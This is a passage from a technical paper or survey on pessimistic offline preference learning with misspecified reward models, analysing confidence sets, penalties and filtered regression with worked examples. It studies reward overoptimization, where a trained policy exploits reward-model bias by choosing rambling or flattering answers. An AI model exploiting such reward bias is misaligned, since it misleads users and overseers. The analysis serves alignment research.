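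The uniform approximator is off by 0.04 on each answer, so $\varepsilon=0.04$. The data projection is accurate on the two common answers but extrapolates their upward trend to the rambling one. With unlimited data, the learner gives the rambling answer, and its regret against the fuller answer is 0.44. The theorem's approximation term is 0.60, with 0.59 from the learned policy and 0.01 from the comparator.

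With less data, the penalty prevents this mistake. The square root in the penalty is larger for the rambling answer (16.3) than for the fuller one (1.3) because the data contain few long answers. With the theorem's constants, $\delta=0.05$ and negligible regularization, the fuller answer has the higher LCB on average until there are about 570,000 ratings, after which the rambling answer does. The penalty protects against this bias only because the biased response is also rare, and the penalty shrinks as data accumulate while the bias stays the same.

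The data projection's average error under the learned policy is at most $\sqrt{C_\infty}\,\varepsilon$, but nothing in the algorithm keeps the probability ratio $C_\infty$ small. Lee and colleagues point out that a developer usually has no useful upper bound on the approximation term. For online learning with a KL penalty, Hong and colleagues leave to future work guarantees based on error under the learner's own policy.

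### With a raised threshold

Now suppose the developer raises the threshold enough to keep the uniform approximator $\bar r$ in the set. Replacing $r^*$ with $\bar r$ changes the average reward of any policy by at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-J(\hat\pi;r^*)&\le V(\pi_{\text{comp}};\bar r)-V(\hat\pi;\bar r)+2\varepsilon\\
&\le V(\pi_{\text{comp}};\bar r)-L(\hat\pi)+2\varepsilon &&(\bar r\text{ is in the set})\\
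&\le \underbrace{V(\pi_{\text{comp}};\bar r)-L(\pi_{\text{comp}})}_{w(\pi_{\text{comp}})}+2\varepsilon &&(\hat\pi\text{ has the highest }L).
\end{aligned}$$

One $\varepsilon$ comes from the comparator and the other from the learned policy. The learner can still lose up to $\varepsilon$ from bias on the responses it chooses, however rare those responses are in the data. In the length example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, while the data projection's error is 0.59.

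The quantity $w(\pi_{\text{comp}})$ is the width of the set at the comparator, and raising the threshold increases it. Xie and colleagues bound the corresponding width in their multi-step setting. For a single step and a comparator whose responses the data cover, their bound is of order $\sqrt C\,(1/\sqrt n+\varepsilon)$, ignoring logarithms and the size of the function class, where $C$ measures how much errors can grow between the data and the comparator. The approximation error $\varepsilon$ is still multiplied by $\sqrt C$, but $C$ now depends on how well the data cover the comparator. The developer can judge the result against a well-covered comparator, whereas without raising the threshold, the amplification depends on which policy the search finds.

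Xie and colleagues account for the learned policy in their definition of approximation error. They require one function in the class to have small squared error under the response distribution of every policy the algorithm might return. This condition is weaker than requiring small error on every response, but much stronger than requiring small error on the data.

### Losing to the reference policy

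With a realizable class, FREEHAND's policy is at least as good as the reference with high probability, at any sample size. Without realizability, the bound above gives a weaker guarantee that the policy is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the reference. This follows from taking the reference as the comparator, because its lead over itself is zero under every reward, so the width is zero and only $2\varepsilon$ remains.

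A direct argument gives a slightly sharper result. The reference has a worst-case lead of zero, so if the search includes the reference, the chosen policy has $L(\hat\pi)\ge0$. Write $\mathrm{TV}(\pi)$ for a policy's total variation distance from the reference. As noted in the previous section, the error of $\bar r$ on the policy's lead is at most $2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi)$. Hence

$$V(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \ge\ L(\hat\pi)-2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ -2\varepsilon.$$

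With a raised threshold, the learned policy is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the reference, and less than that if it stays close to the reference.

Without inflation, the loss can be much larger. In a version of the length example with comparisons instead of ratings, 99.9% of pairs compare the brief answer with the fuller one, and the rest compare it with the rambling one. As data accumulate, the uninflated set shrinks to a reward that scores the rambling answer 0.33 above the brief one. If the reference always gives the brief answer, FREEHAND switches to the rambling answer and calculates a worst-case lead of 0.33, but that answer is actually 0.40 worse, a loss of ten times $\varepsilon$.

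If the developer allows $\varepsilon^2/2=0.0008$ nats per comparison, the uniform approximator stays in the set. With unlimited data, the set then contains rewards with slopes from about −0.44 to 1.09 per thousand words. Some of these rewards rank every longer answer below the brief one, so the learner stays with the reference. It avoids the loss of 0.40 but gives up the 0.04 it could have gained from the fuller answer.

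For ratings, the data projection gives a general bound on the uninflated learner's loss. If the reference generated the data, then with unlimited data the loss is at most $(\sqrt{C_\infty}+1)\varepsilon$. The $\sqrt{C_\infty}\,\varepsilon$ term bounds the error on the learned policy, and the remaining $\varepsilon$ bounds the error on the reference.

### With a penalty that covers the true reward

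If the penalty $\Gamma$ is large enough to bound the estimation error everywhere, the lower bound is valid for the true reward. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the learned policy's term can then only reduce the regret, so it can be dropped from the regret bound. This leaves the bound of Jin and colleagues, which is twice the average penalty on the optimal policy's choices. The argument requires only that the penalty be valid, so it still holds when the reward class is misspecified.

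For a linear class, the penalty from the previous section has a part that varies with the response and a constant $\varepsilon$. A constant penalty does not change the chosen policy, so the constant adds $2\varepsilon$ to the regret bound, the same as with a raised threshold.

The previous section's distance penalty, which grows as a policy moves away from the reference, can change the choice. Let $L'(\pi)=L(\pi)-2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi)$, with the uniform approximator still in the set. Then $L'(\pi)\le V(\pi;r^*)$ for every policy, which restores the second premise of the realizable argument. The reference has $L'=0$, so a learner that maximizes $L'$ never does worse than the reference when the uniform approximator is in the set. Its regret against any other comparator satisfies

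$$V(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-V(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \le\ V(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-L'(\pi_{\text{comp}})\ \le\ w(\pi_{\text{comp}})+4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{comp}}).$$

This bound can be $2\varepsilon$ worse than the one for a raised threshold alone when the comparator is far from the reference, but it is better when the comparator differs from the reference on less than half its probability. The table compares the three approaches. The first row omits sampling error.

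| Method | Most the learned policy's reward can be overvalued | Regret against a comparator | Most it can lose against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation (ratings) | $\sqrt{C_\infty}\,\varepsilon$ | data projection's error on both policies | $(\sqrt{C_\infty}+1)\varepsilon$ |
| Raised threshold | $\varepsilon$ | $w+2\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ |
| Raised threshold and distance penalty | 0 | $w+4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{comp}})$ | 0 |

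Overvaluation means the uniform approximator's error on average reward in the second row and the penalized lead over the reference in the third. Both rows depend on a correct value of $\varepsilon$.

### When every reward in the class overrates the same answer

Raising the threshold helps only if the class contains a reward that ranks the responses better. Suppose a prompt has a plain answer, a careful answer and a flattering answer, and the reference always gives the plain one. The true reward of the careful answer is 0.2 higher than that of the plain answer, and the true reward of the flattering answer is 0.3 lower. Under each reward in the class, the careful answer scores $\theta$ higher than the plain one and the flattering answer scores $\theta+0.1$ higher, for some $\theta$ between 0 and 0.3, so the class cannot represent the harm done by flattery.

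Every reward model in the class overestimates the flattering answer's lead over the reference by at least 0.4. The flattering answer therefore has a worst-case lead of at least 0.1 whichever subset of the class the learner uses as its confidence set. It also always beats the careful answer by 0.1, so FREEHAND gives the flattering answer at every threshold and sample size. In true reward, that answer is 0.3 worse than the reference and 0.5 worse than the careful answer.

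The same holds for any class. If every member puts response $x$ at least $m$ ahead of response $y$, then so does the member of the confidence set that gives $x$ its lowest lead. The worst-case lead of $y$ is therefore at least $m$ below that of $x$. Enlarging the set within the class cannot reverse an ordering on which every member agrees.

This example also shows that the limit on losses against the reference is tight. If the careful answer is unavailable, $\varepsilon=0.2$. With the uniform approximator in the set, the flattering answer has a worst-case lead of 0.1 but a true lead of exactly $0.1-2\varepsilon=-0.3$. As the worst-case lead approaches zero, the loss approaches $2\varepsilon$, and the learner still strictly prefers the worse answer.

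A penalty that doesn't come from the reward class can prevent the mistake. With all three answers available, $\varepsilon=0.3$, so the distance penalty subtracts 0.6 from any policy that never gives the plain answer. The flattering answer's worst-case lead is at most 0.4 before the penalty, so the penalty makes it negative. The careful answer doesn't overcome the penalty either, so the learner keeps the plain answer. It avoids the flattering answer's loss of 0.3 but misses the careful answer's gain of 0.2.

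Labels can reveal the bias if they include comparisons between the flattering answer and the plain one. The flattering answer truly wins 43% of the time, but every reward function in the class predicts at least 52%, so a few hundred such comparisons would be enough to show that none of them fits. Disagreement within the class doesn't reveal the bias, because every reward function scores the flattering answer exactly 0.1 above the careful one.

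Some practical methods treat disagreement as a sign of bias. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) trains several value networks and penalizes actions on which the networks disagree or human annotations vary. It explicitly assumes that some function of this uncertainty bounds the reward misspecification. A shared bias breaks that assumption, because the networks can agree and the annotations can be consistent even when the learned reward overrates a response.

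*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies an LCB to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates several responses and a scoring rule selects one. The method subtracts from each response's reward a penalty that should be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. The argument for the method is that this keeps the penalized reward below the true reward, as a valid penalty must. The penalty can counteract a shared bias when the overrated response is unusual, like the rambling answer. But if flattery is common in the model's ordinary output, the penalty on it will be small and the bias will remain.

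### Noise and bias

For a learner without inflation, the LCB's error on any response has two parts:

$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}-r^*=\underbrace{(\hat r_{\text{LCB}}-\tilde r)}_{\text{noise, after the penalty}}+\underbrace{(\tilde r-r^*)}_{\text{bias}}.$$

If the penalty is valid for the data projection, the noise part is at most zero for every response simultaneously. Pessimism therefore still prevents the learner from picking a response because a few lucky ratings inflated its estimate, which was the failure in the bandit with a hundred rarely observed actions. This protection does not require a correct reward class.

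The bias part can still lead the search to a worse response. Suppose a thousand responses have equal true rewards, and the data projection's errors on them are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.05. The largest error will be about 0.16. If one more response is truly better by 0.1 and has no error, the learner will almost certainly choose an overrated response instead, even with unlimited data. Noise with the same standard deviation would cause the same mistake, but a hundred times as much data would reduce that standard deviation to 0.005, and the learner would then choose the better response.

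With the uniform approximator in the set, the learner can still exploit a bias that all the remaining rewards share, but its gain from doing so is limited by $\varepsilon$. If the rewards in the set differ on a biased response, as they do on the rambling answer, the worst case takes the lower value and the learner avoids the response. So pessimism can also remove part of the bias problem, provided the class contains a reward without the bias and the threshold keeps that reward in the set.

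### The constant error in learning without pessimism

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse the usual RLHF procedure, with a KL penalty but no confidence set, when the reward class is misspecified. They assume that labels follow Bradley–Terry, that some linear reward is within $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ of the true reward everywhere, and that the optimal KL-regularized policy belongs to the policy class. There are finitely many prompts and responses, and the developer solves both optimization problems exactly. Their Theorem 6.1 bounds the shortfall from the best policy by

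$$D(\hat\pi)+\widetilde\Theta\big(\Lambda_R\sqrt{d_R/n}\big)+2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}.$$

The term $D(\hat\pi)$ comes from the KL penalty, and $d_R$ is the number of reward features. The factor $\Lambda_R$ grows when the data cover any feature direction poorly, so this learner needs broader coverage than one that only has to match a well-covered comparator. Collecting more data does not change the last term.

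The proof splits the error of the fitted reward into two parts. The first is the distance from the true reward to the uniform approximator, which contributes $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$. The second is the distance from the uniform approximator to the fitted reward. Nika and colleagues reuse their earlier Theorem 4.1 for this part, but that theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class. Without that assumption, the fitted reward converges to the data projection, which can be far from the uniform approximator.

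In the length example, suppose the reference gives the three answers equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.01. With unlimited comparisons in the proportions given above, the fitted reward scores the rambling answer well above the other two, and the trained policy gives it almost every time. The policy's shortfall is 0.44, although $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is 0.08 and the KL penalty is at most 0.011. The constant $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is therefore justified only when the fit approaches a uniform approximator. Otherwise, the persistent error is the data projection's error on the comparator and the learned policy, as in the theorem of Lee and colleagues.

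For DPO, Nika and colleagues give a bound in which the extra term is the smaller of $2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ and a multiple of the KL weight times a divergence between the best policy in the class and the best unrestricted policy. They conclude that DPO can reduce its extra error by lowering the KL weight as data accumulate, provided that this divergence stays bounded. But lowering the weight also makes the unrestricted policy concentrate on the best responses. If the policy class cannot match that concentration, the divergence grows about as fast as the weight shrinks, and their product does not vanish.

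*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data. When only the reward class is wrong, RLHF does no better than DPO, and when only the policy class is wrong, DPO does no better than RLHF. If both are wrong and the two classes correspond exactly, the methods perform equally well. Skipping the reward model therefore removes the assumption that the reward class is realizable, but not the assumption that the policy class is.

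### Whether a good enough network makes the problem negligible

Reward models are usually large neural networks, which can represent far more than a linear function of length, so for some datasets their approximation error is too small to matter. In the earlier linear calculation with 100 features and unit noise, approximation error overtakes sampling error at about 40,000 observations when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and at about four million when it is 0.005. In the second case, a developer with 50,000 observations would gain more from reducing noise than from inflating the set.

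But a richer class makes the other terms in the bound larger. Zhan and colleagues show that if the class contains every function, their coverage coefficient can rise to its upper limit, $\sqrt{C_{\text{tr}}}$. This limit is 100 if the comparator always gives a response that appears once in 10,000 samples. The restrictions that cause approximation error also let the learner generalize from common responses to rare ones.

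In the length example, an unrestricted class would contain rewards that fit all the common answers and still give the rambling answer a low value. With little or no data on that answer, pessimism would avoid it. But it would also avoid every other rare answer, including better ones. A more flexible class can replace bias with a wider confidence set, which makes the learner safer but reduces its improvement on the reference. Lee and colleagues observe that one can enlarge a class until it contains the true reward if one ignores statistical complexity. They also prove that no selection method can balance approximation, complexity and coverage optimally in general.

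The networks developers train may also be less flexible than the argument requires. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* notes that realizability is doubtful when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, and cites a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. A larger network would not help if the true reward depends on information the network doesn't receive, such as what the user intends to do with the answer.

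High accuracy on held-out comparisons also does not show that pessimism guards against overoptimization, because those comparisons may not include the learned policy's responses. In the length example, the data projection would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.02 on a test set with the same mix of ratings, half that of the uniform approximator. The policy trained on the data projection would produce only rambling answers, on which the projection's error is 0.59.

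## Confidence sets designed to keep a good approximator

Raising the threshold keeps the uniform approximator in the confidence set, but it also admits rewards that are badly wrong on rare responses. Two other designs change how the learner compares candidates. Disagreement-based regression, introduced by Amortila and colleagues, compares two candidates only on the responses where they clearly differ, which keeps the uniform approximator in the set. Robust universal inference, introduced by Park and colleagues, tests each candidate against a pilot estimate and keeps the data projection in the set.

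### Comparing candidates only where they disagree

In this section, $x$ is a prompt with its response, $y$ is a numerical rating, and $\tau$ is a threshold. In the earlier example with actions A and B, least squares selected $f_2$ because $f_1$'s small errors on B, which had 99% of the ratings, added more to the total squared error than $f_2$'s error of 0.49 on A.

Amortila and colleagues show that minimizing the largest residual instead of the average can fail when labels are noisy. Preference labels are noisy yes/no labels. Suppose such a label is positive a quarter of the time and the class contains the constant predictions 1/4 and 1/2. Once a positive label appears, the largest residual is 3/4 for the correct prediction and 1/2 for the wrong one, so the learner picks the wrong one however much data it has.

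Their own method keeps the squared loss and adds a filter. Let $W_{f,g}(x)$ equal 1 if $|f(x)-g(x)|\ge\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The learner computes

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_{f,g}(x_i)\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

The sum is the margin by which the rival $g$ beats the candidate $f$ on the responses where they differ. A candidate's score is its largest such margin over all rivals. The score is never negative, because a candidate's margin against itself is zero. A score of zero means that no rival beats the candidate.

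The method works because no rival can beat the uniform approximator $\bar r$ on average, provided that $\tau\ge2\varepsilon$. The proof takes three steps.

1. For a fixed $x$, the noise in the rating cancels from the difference in expected squared loss, leaving $(f(x)-r^*(x))^2-(\bar r(x)-r^*(x))^2$.
2. If $f$ and $\bar r$ dispute $x$, they differ by at least $\tau$. Since $\bar r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, $f$ is at least $\tau-\varepsilon$ away from it.
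3. The difference in step 1 is therefore at least $(\tau-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=\tau^2-2\tau\varepsilon$, which is not negative when $\tau\ge2\varepsilon$.

The same inequality holds at every disputed response, so it holds on average over them under any data distribution. On the undisputed responses, $f$ is within $\tau$ of $\bar r$, and hence within $\tau+\varepsilon$ of the true reward, so ignoring them does limited harm.

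Noise in a finite sample could still make a rival score better than $\bar r$. Amortila and colleagues set $\tau=3\varepsilon$, which makes the variance of each filtered term at most 12 times its mean. When a rival's expected disadvantage is small, the noise in the comparison is therefore small too, and the sampling error shrinks like $1/n$.

For a class with $M$ members and a test distribution whose density is at most $C$ times that of the data, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the mean squared error under the test distribution is at most

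$$17\,\varepsilon^2+O\Big(\frac{C\log(M/\delta)}{n}\Big).$$

Responses on which $\hat r$ is off by less than $4\varepsilon$ contribute at most $16\varepsilon^2$, and the uniform approximator's own error on the rest adds at most $\varepsilon^2$, for a total constant error of $17\varepsilon^2$. For least squares, the constant error can be as large as $C\varepsilon^2$. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is 0.25, against 0.0425 for the filtered method. If $C$ is below 17, the filter gives no better guarantee than least squares. Setting $\tau=2\varepsilon$ lowers the filter's factor from 17 to 10, but the sampling error then shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

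The theorem also limits the share of the data on which $\hat r$ is off by $4\varepsilon$ or more to at most about $3.6\log(2M/\delta)/(n\varepsilon^2)$. For a million candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this limit is 2.5% with a million ratings and 0.025% with a hundred million. Least squares has no comparable guarantee when no reward in the class is correct.

Amplification is a worst case for least squares, and some datasets avoid it. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), a study of active learning, splits the test error into the approximator's squared error, the squared distance from the approximator to the fitted function, and a cross term. The cross term is negative when the approximator's deviation from the truth and the fitted function's deviation from the approximator have opposite signs. For $f_2$ on action A, they have the same sign, and the three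 terms are 0.0025, 0.1936 and 0.0440.

### The filter on actions A and B

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the threshold is $\tau=0.15$. The two candidates differ by 0.44 on A and by 0.05 on B, so the filter discards every rating of B. On A, the squared errors are 0.0025 for $f_1$ and 0.2401 for $f_2$. Averaged over all the data, the filtered squared error of $f_1$ is lower by $0.01\times0.2376\approx0.0024$, so the learner picks $f_1$.

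The filter needs few ratings in this example. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, a single rating of A favours $f_1$ about 99.6% of the time, and a dataset of 1,000 ratings includes about ten ratings of A. Least squares almost always made the wrong choice with a million ratings.

The filter cannot separate candidates that are close to each other everywhere. Suppose the class contains $f_1$ and a third reward $f_3$, which gives A 0.19 and B 0.11. The two rewards differ by 0.14 on both actions, so there are no disputed responses and both candidates score zero. The learner may therefore return $f_3$, which ranks A first. Least squares would have rejected $f_3$ quickly, because $f_3$ is off by 0.19 on every response. The filter protects against large errors on rare responses but loses some accuracy on common ones.

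### A version space from the same loss

Amortila and colleagues also use the filtered loss to define a confidence set for GOLF, an online algorithm for multi-step problems. Before each episode, GOLF keeps every value function that no rival beats by more than a total of $\beta$ on the data so far, at any step. It then follows the function in the set that predicts the highest value. The filter is their only change to the algorithm. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, they bound the total regret by

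$$O\Big(\varepsilon HT+H\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\,T\log(THM/\delta)\log T}\Big),$$

where $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single distribution could cover every policy. The approximation error $\varepsilon$ is not multiplied by any power of $C_{\text{cov}}$.

The slack $\beta$ is a constant times $\log(THM/\delta)$, whereas an inflated least-squares set needs an extra $\varepsilon^2$ of slack for every observation. Here the filter accounts for misspecification, because no other model in the class fits the disputed data better than the uniform approximator does. The slack can therefore stay almost as small as in the realizable case.

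GOLF is optimistic, but an offline learner can use the same kind of set with the opposite rule. The following is an adaptation for ratings in a one-step problem, derived from the lemmas of Amortila and colleagues; their paper does not contain it. For rewards and ratings between 0 and 1 and $\tau=3\varepsilon$, define

$$\mathcal R_\tau=\Big\{r\in\mathcal G:\ \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nW_{r,g}(x_i)\big[(r(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\big]\le\frac{40\log(M/\delta)}{3n}\Big\}$$

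and choose the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest worst-case average reward over $\mathcal R_\tau$. Ratings determine the absolute level of reward, so the objective needs no reference term.

Their concentration lemma implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the set contains $\bar r$, and every other member has an expected filtered disadvantage of at most $160\log(M/\delta)/(3n)$ against it. On a disputed response, the squared distance from a member $r$ to $\bar r$ is at most three times its expected disadvantage there. If the comparator produces no response more than $C$ times as often as the data do, the average distance under the comparator is therefore at most

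$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{comp}}}|r-\bar r|\ \le\ 3\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{160\,C\log(M/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The $3\varepsilon$ covers undisputed responses. The earlier argument for a set containing $\bar r$ adds $2\varepsilon$, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-J(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \le\ 5\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{160\,C\log(M/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The only coverage in the bound is the comparator's, as in the realizable case, and $C$ multiplies only the sampling error. The bound for a raised threshold also had a term of order $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$.

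In the example with A and B, $f_1$ stays in this set at every sample size, except by chance, and $f_2$ leaves after about 21,000 ratings on average. The learner picks B before and after that point. If the class contains $f_1$ and $f_3$, both stay, and the worst-case values are 0.05 for A and 0.11 for B. The pessimistic learner then correctly picks B, whereas regression could have returned the wrong function.

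Raising the threshold also led to B, so we need a different example to show what the filter adds. Suppose the rare action is better.

| Action | Share of data | True reward | Uniform approximator | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| B | 99% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The rival has a mean squared error of 0.0020, compared with 0.0025 for the approximator. An ordinary least-squares set eventually keeps only the rival, so the learner picks B. A set with an allowance of $\varepsilon^2=0.0025$ keeps both rewards indefinitely, so A's worst-case value stays at 0.15 and the learner again picks B, losing 0.30. The filtered set drops the rival after about 25,000 ratings, and the learner then picks A, an improvement it misses when using the set with the allowance.

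### Carrying the filter to comparisons

The simplest extension to preference data treats each compared pair as $x$ and the label as $y$, equal to 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. The learner applies the filtered squared loss to predicted win probabilities. The theorem holds without change if some member of the class predicts every win probability to within $\varepsilon_p$. Under Bradley–Terry, $\varepsilon_p\le\varepsilon/2$, because an error of $2\varepsilon$ in a reward difference changes the win probability by at most a quarter of that amount. If Bradley–Terry is wrong, $\varepsilon_p$ must also include the resulting error.

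In the version of the example where annotators compare A or B with a fixed third response, a threshold of 0.04 on the probability scale leaves only the comparisons involving A. The filtered set then drops $f_2$ after about 345,000 labels.

Converting probabilities back to rewards is difficult because it can multiply errors by up to $\kappa$, the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope. If two reward models' predicted probabilities differ by just under $3\varepsilon_p$, their reward differences can be up to about $7.6\varepsilon$ apart when $r_{\max}=1$, and more than $200\varepsilon$ apart when $r_{\max}=5$. For rewards with a wide range, the sigmoid's saturation could replace poor coverage as the source of error amplification.

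Combining the log-likelihood with a filter on reward differences may avoid this. Suppose the filter keeps only pairs on which a rival's predicted difference is at least $6\varepsilon$ from the uniform approximator's. The approximator's prediction is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true difference $\Delta^*$, so the rival's is off by at least $4\varepsilon$. The second derivative of the KL divergence from the true label probabilities, with respect to the predicted difference, is the sigmoid's slope, which changes by at most a factor of $e^t$ when the difference moves by $t$. The KL divergence for a prediction off by $s$ is therefore between $\sigma'(\Delta^*)(e^{-s}-1+s)$ and $\sigma'(\Delta^*)(e^{s}-1-s)$. For every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.7, the lower bound at $4\varepsilon$ exceeds the upper bound at $2\varepsilon$, so the approximator again has the higher expected log-likelihood on every pair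 the filter keeps.

This derivation replaces only the non-negativity lemma. A full guarantee would also need a variance bound for the filtered log-likelihood, and Amortila and colleagues leave losses other than squared error to future work. The dataset would also have to cover pairs with one response from the comparator and the other from the reference. If it pairs independent responses from two policies, one of which is the reference, then the other policy only has to cover the comparator's responses.

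### Testing each candidate against a pilot

Robust universal inference instead aims to identify the candidate that fits best on average. Like ordinary universal inference, it uses half the data for a pilot estimate. Park and colleagues use the other half to test, for each candidate, the hypothesis that it fits the true distribution at least as well as the pilot. The confidence set contains every candidate that the test does not reject.

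By definition, the projection fits at least as well as any pilot from the class, so the tested hypothesis is true for it. Because the pilot comes from separate data, a test with error rate $\alpha$ rejects the projection with probability at most $\alpha$. This coverage guarantee holds even if the class contains no correct reward and the pilot fits poorly.

The ordinary universal set uses the same log-likelihood ratio but takes its cutoff from Markov's inequality, which requires a correct model. For the KL target, Park and colleagues estimate the ratio's standard deviation $\hat s$ and allow an average log-likelihood deficit of $z_\alpha\hat s/\sqrt{n_0}$, where $n_0$ is the size of the testing half and $z_\alpha$ is a normal quantile. They add a little noise so that $\hat s$ is never close to zero. If each label's log-ratio lies in an interval of width $B$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the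 cutoff $B\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)/(2n_0)}$, which is valid at every sample size.

In the earlier case, two rewards predict win rates of 3/4 and 1/4 when the true rate is 0.50001. With 10,000 labels, the ordinary split set allows a total deficit of 3.0 nats on the testing half and excludes the better reward about 24% of the time. The normal cutoff allows about 128 nats and excludes it about 5% of the time, as intended. Disagreement-based regression keeps both rewards. The closer prediction is off by about 0.25, so the filter's threshold is about 0.75, and no pair counts as a disagreement between the two rewards.

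The choice of divergence determines which member of the class the set protects.

| Target | Statistic | Guarantee | Limit as data grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Log-likelihood ratio, possibly unbounded | Contains the data projection with probability near $1-\alpha$ if the ratio has slightly more than two moments | Data projection |
| Density power | Powers of the label probabilities, bounded for labels | Contains the density-power projection with probability at least $1-\alpha$ | Density-power projection |
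| Hellinger | Bounded transform of the likelihood ratio | Contains some member within 2.41 times the smallest Hellinger distance, with probability near $1-\alpha$ | That wider neighbourhood |

The density-power family of divergences has a parameter $\beta$, with $\beta=0$ giving the KL divergence and $\beta=1$ giving the squared distance between probabilities, which for preference labels is twice the squared error in the win rate. Larger values reduce the influence of improbable observations, which helps when likelihood ratios are unbounded but usually loses some efficiency. In one simulation by Park and colleagues, an event has true probability $0.8/n$ and the class allows 0 or any probability from 1/2 up. The KL target is 1/2, and even the new KL set contains it only about 80% of the time at a nominal 95%. The density-power set contains its own target, 0, at the nominal rate. Bounded rewards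 already keep likelihood ratios bounded, so changing the divergence helps a preference learner less.

Park and colleagues prove that the divergence of the worst member of the set exceeds the projection's by at most the order of

$$\eta_n+\mathfrak R_n+B\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)/n}.$$

Here $\eta_n$ is the pilot's excess and $\mathfrak R_n$ measures the richness of the class. For a simple class with a good pilot, the expression shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The Hellinger set can shrink only to its wider neighbourhood. One simulation used 1,000 observations, 5% of them from a much wider distribution than the model assumed. The ordinary split set, with nominal coverage of 95%, contained the KL projection 90% of the time, and the new KL set contained it 98% of the time.

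That extra coverage makes the confidence sets wider. Takatsu traces the excess to the test statistic's scale and bias and corrects for both, which gives exact coverage in large samples if the product of two estimation errors is small enough. The correction relies on smooth parametric models, a stronger assumption than the original method makes.

Dey, Martin and Williams (2024), in *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers*, replace the log-likelihood with any loss and obtain sets that are valid at every sample size. They multiply the loss by a learning rate $\omega$ and assume that $\mathbb E\exp[-\omega(\ell(r)-\ell(\tilde r))]\le1$ for every candidate $r$, where $\tilde r$ minimizes the expected loss $\mathbb E\,\ell(r)$. This inequality is the likelihood-ratio step from the realizable proof, but here it has to be assumed. In the near-tie above, the inequality holds only for $\omega$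 up to about 0.000036, so the set must allow a deficit of about 82,000 nats. They choose $\omega$ from the data, which works well in their simulations.

All these sets share a weakness when used for pessimism because their targets are averages over the data. In the original example with A and B, the data projection is the misleading reward $f_2$, so a set that reliably contains the projection reliably keeps $f_2$. With squared error as the loss, the wider cutoff only delays the removal of $f_1$. At a million ratings, $f_1$ is still in the set about 18% of the time, compared with under 0.1% for the ordinary version space, and at ten million it is almost never in the set. The looser Hellinger guarantee doesn't help either. In the comparison version of this example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ fit almost equally well, so a set containing only $f_2$ satisfies the guarantee.

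### What the filter requires

Disagreement-based regression protects $f_1$, but it needs a value for $\varepsilon$, which the next section discusses. The guarantee also depends on measuring $\varepsilon$ in the sup norm. Suppose the class contains only $f_2$, whose root-mean-square error on the data is about 0.05. Any learner that must return a member of the class then returns $f_2$, which has an error of 0.49 on A. Amortila and colleagues use this kind of example to show that such learners cannot avoid amplification when only the average error is known to be small.

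Computation is a more immediate obstacle. The filter includes or excludes ratings as the candidates change, so the objective is neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues say it does not appear tractable. The pessimistic version also requires a search over policies, in addition to the one over rivals. They suggest seeking a more efficient procedure, perhaps one that can call an ordinary regression solver.

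Their theorem also assumes a finite class, although they expect the result to extend beyond finite classes. A neural network with stored weights technically belongs to a finite class, but for seven billion 16-bit weights $\log M$ is about 78 billion, which would make the sampling term too large to be useful for any real preference dataset. A useful extension would have to replace $\log M$ with a finer measure of complexity.

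Coverage is probably the hardest condition for language models to meet. The constant $C$ is a ratio of probabilities for whole responses. If a policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more likely than the reference does, the ratio for that answer is $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$. With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, it would then take about 3.7 billion ratings to bring the sampling term in the pessimistic bound below 0.1.

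Developers often hope for a weaker kind of coverage, in which the data contain the right features even if they rarely contain the right responses. For linear rewards, this means that every feature direction important to the policy also varies in the data. Under this condition, the misspecification error $\varepsilon$ can again be amplified. Amortila and colleagues cite lower bounds, including one by Lattimore and colleagues, which imply that no sample-efficient method can avoid an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\text{feat}}}$ in the worst case, where $C_{\text{feat}}$ is the corresponding ratio for features. In multi-step offline problems, Amortila and colleagues' filtered algorithm achieves an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ only by requiring bounded probability ratios for every policy that the class can induce.

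## When the size of the approximation error is unknown

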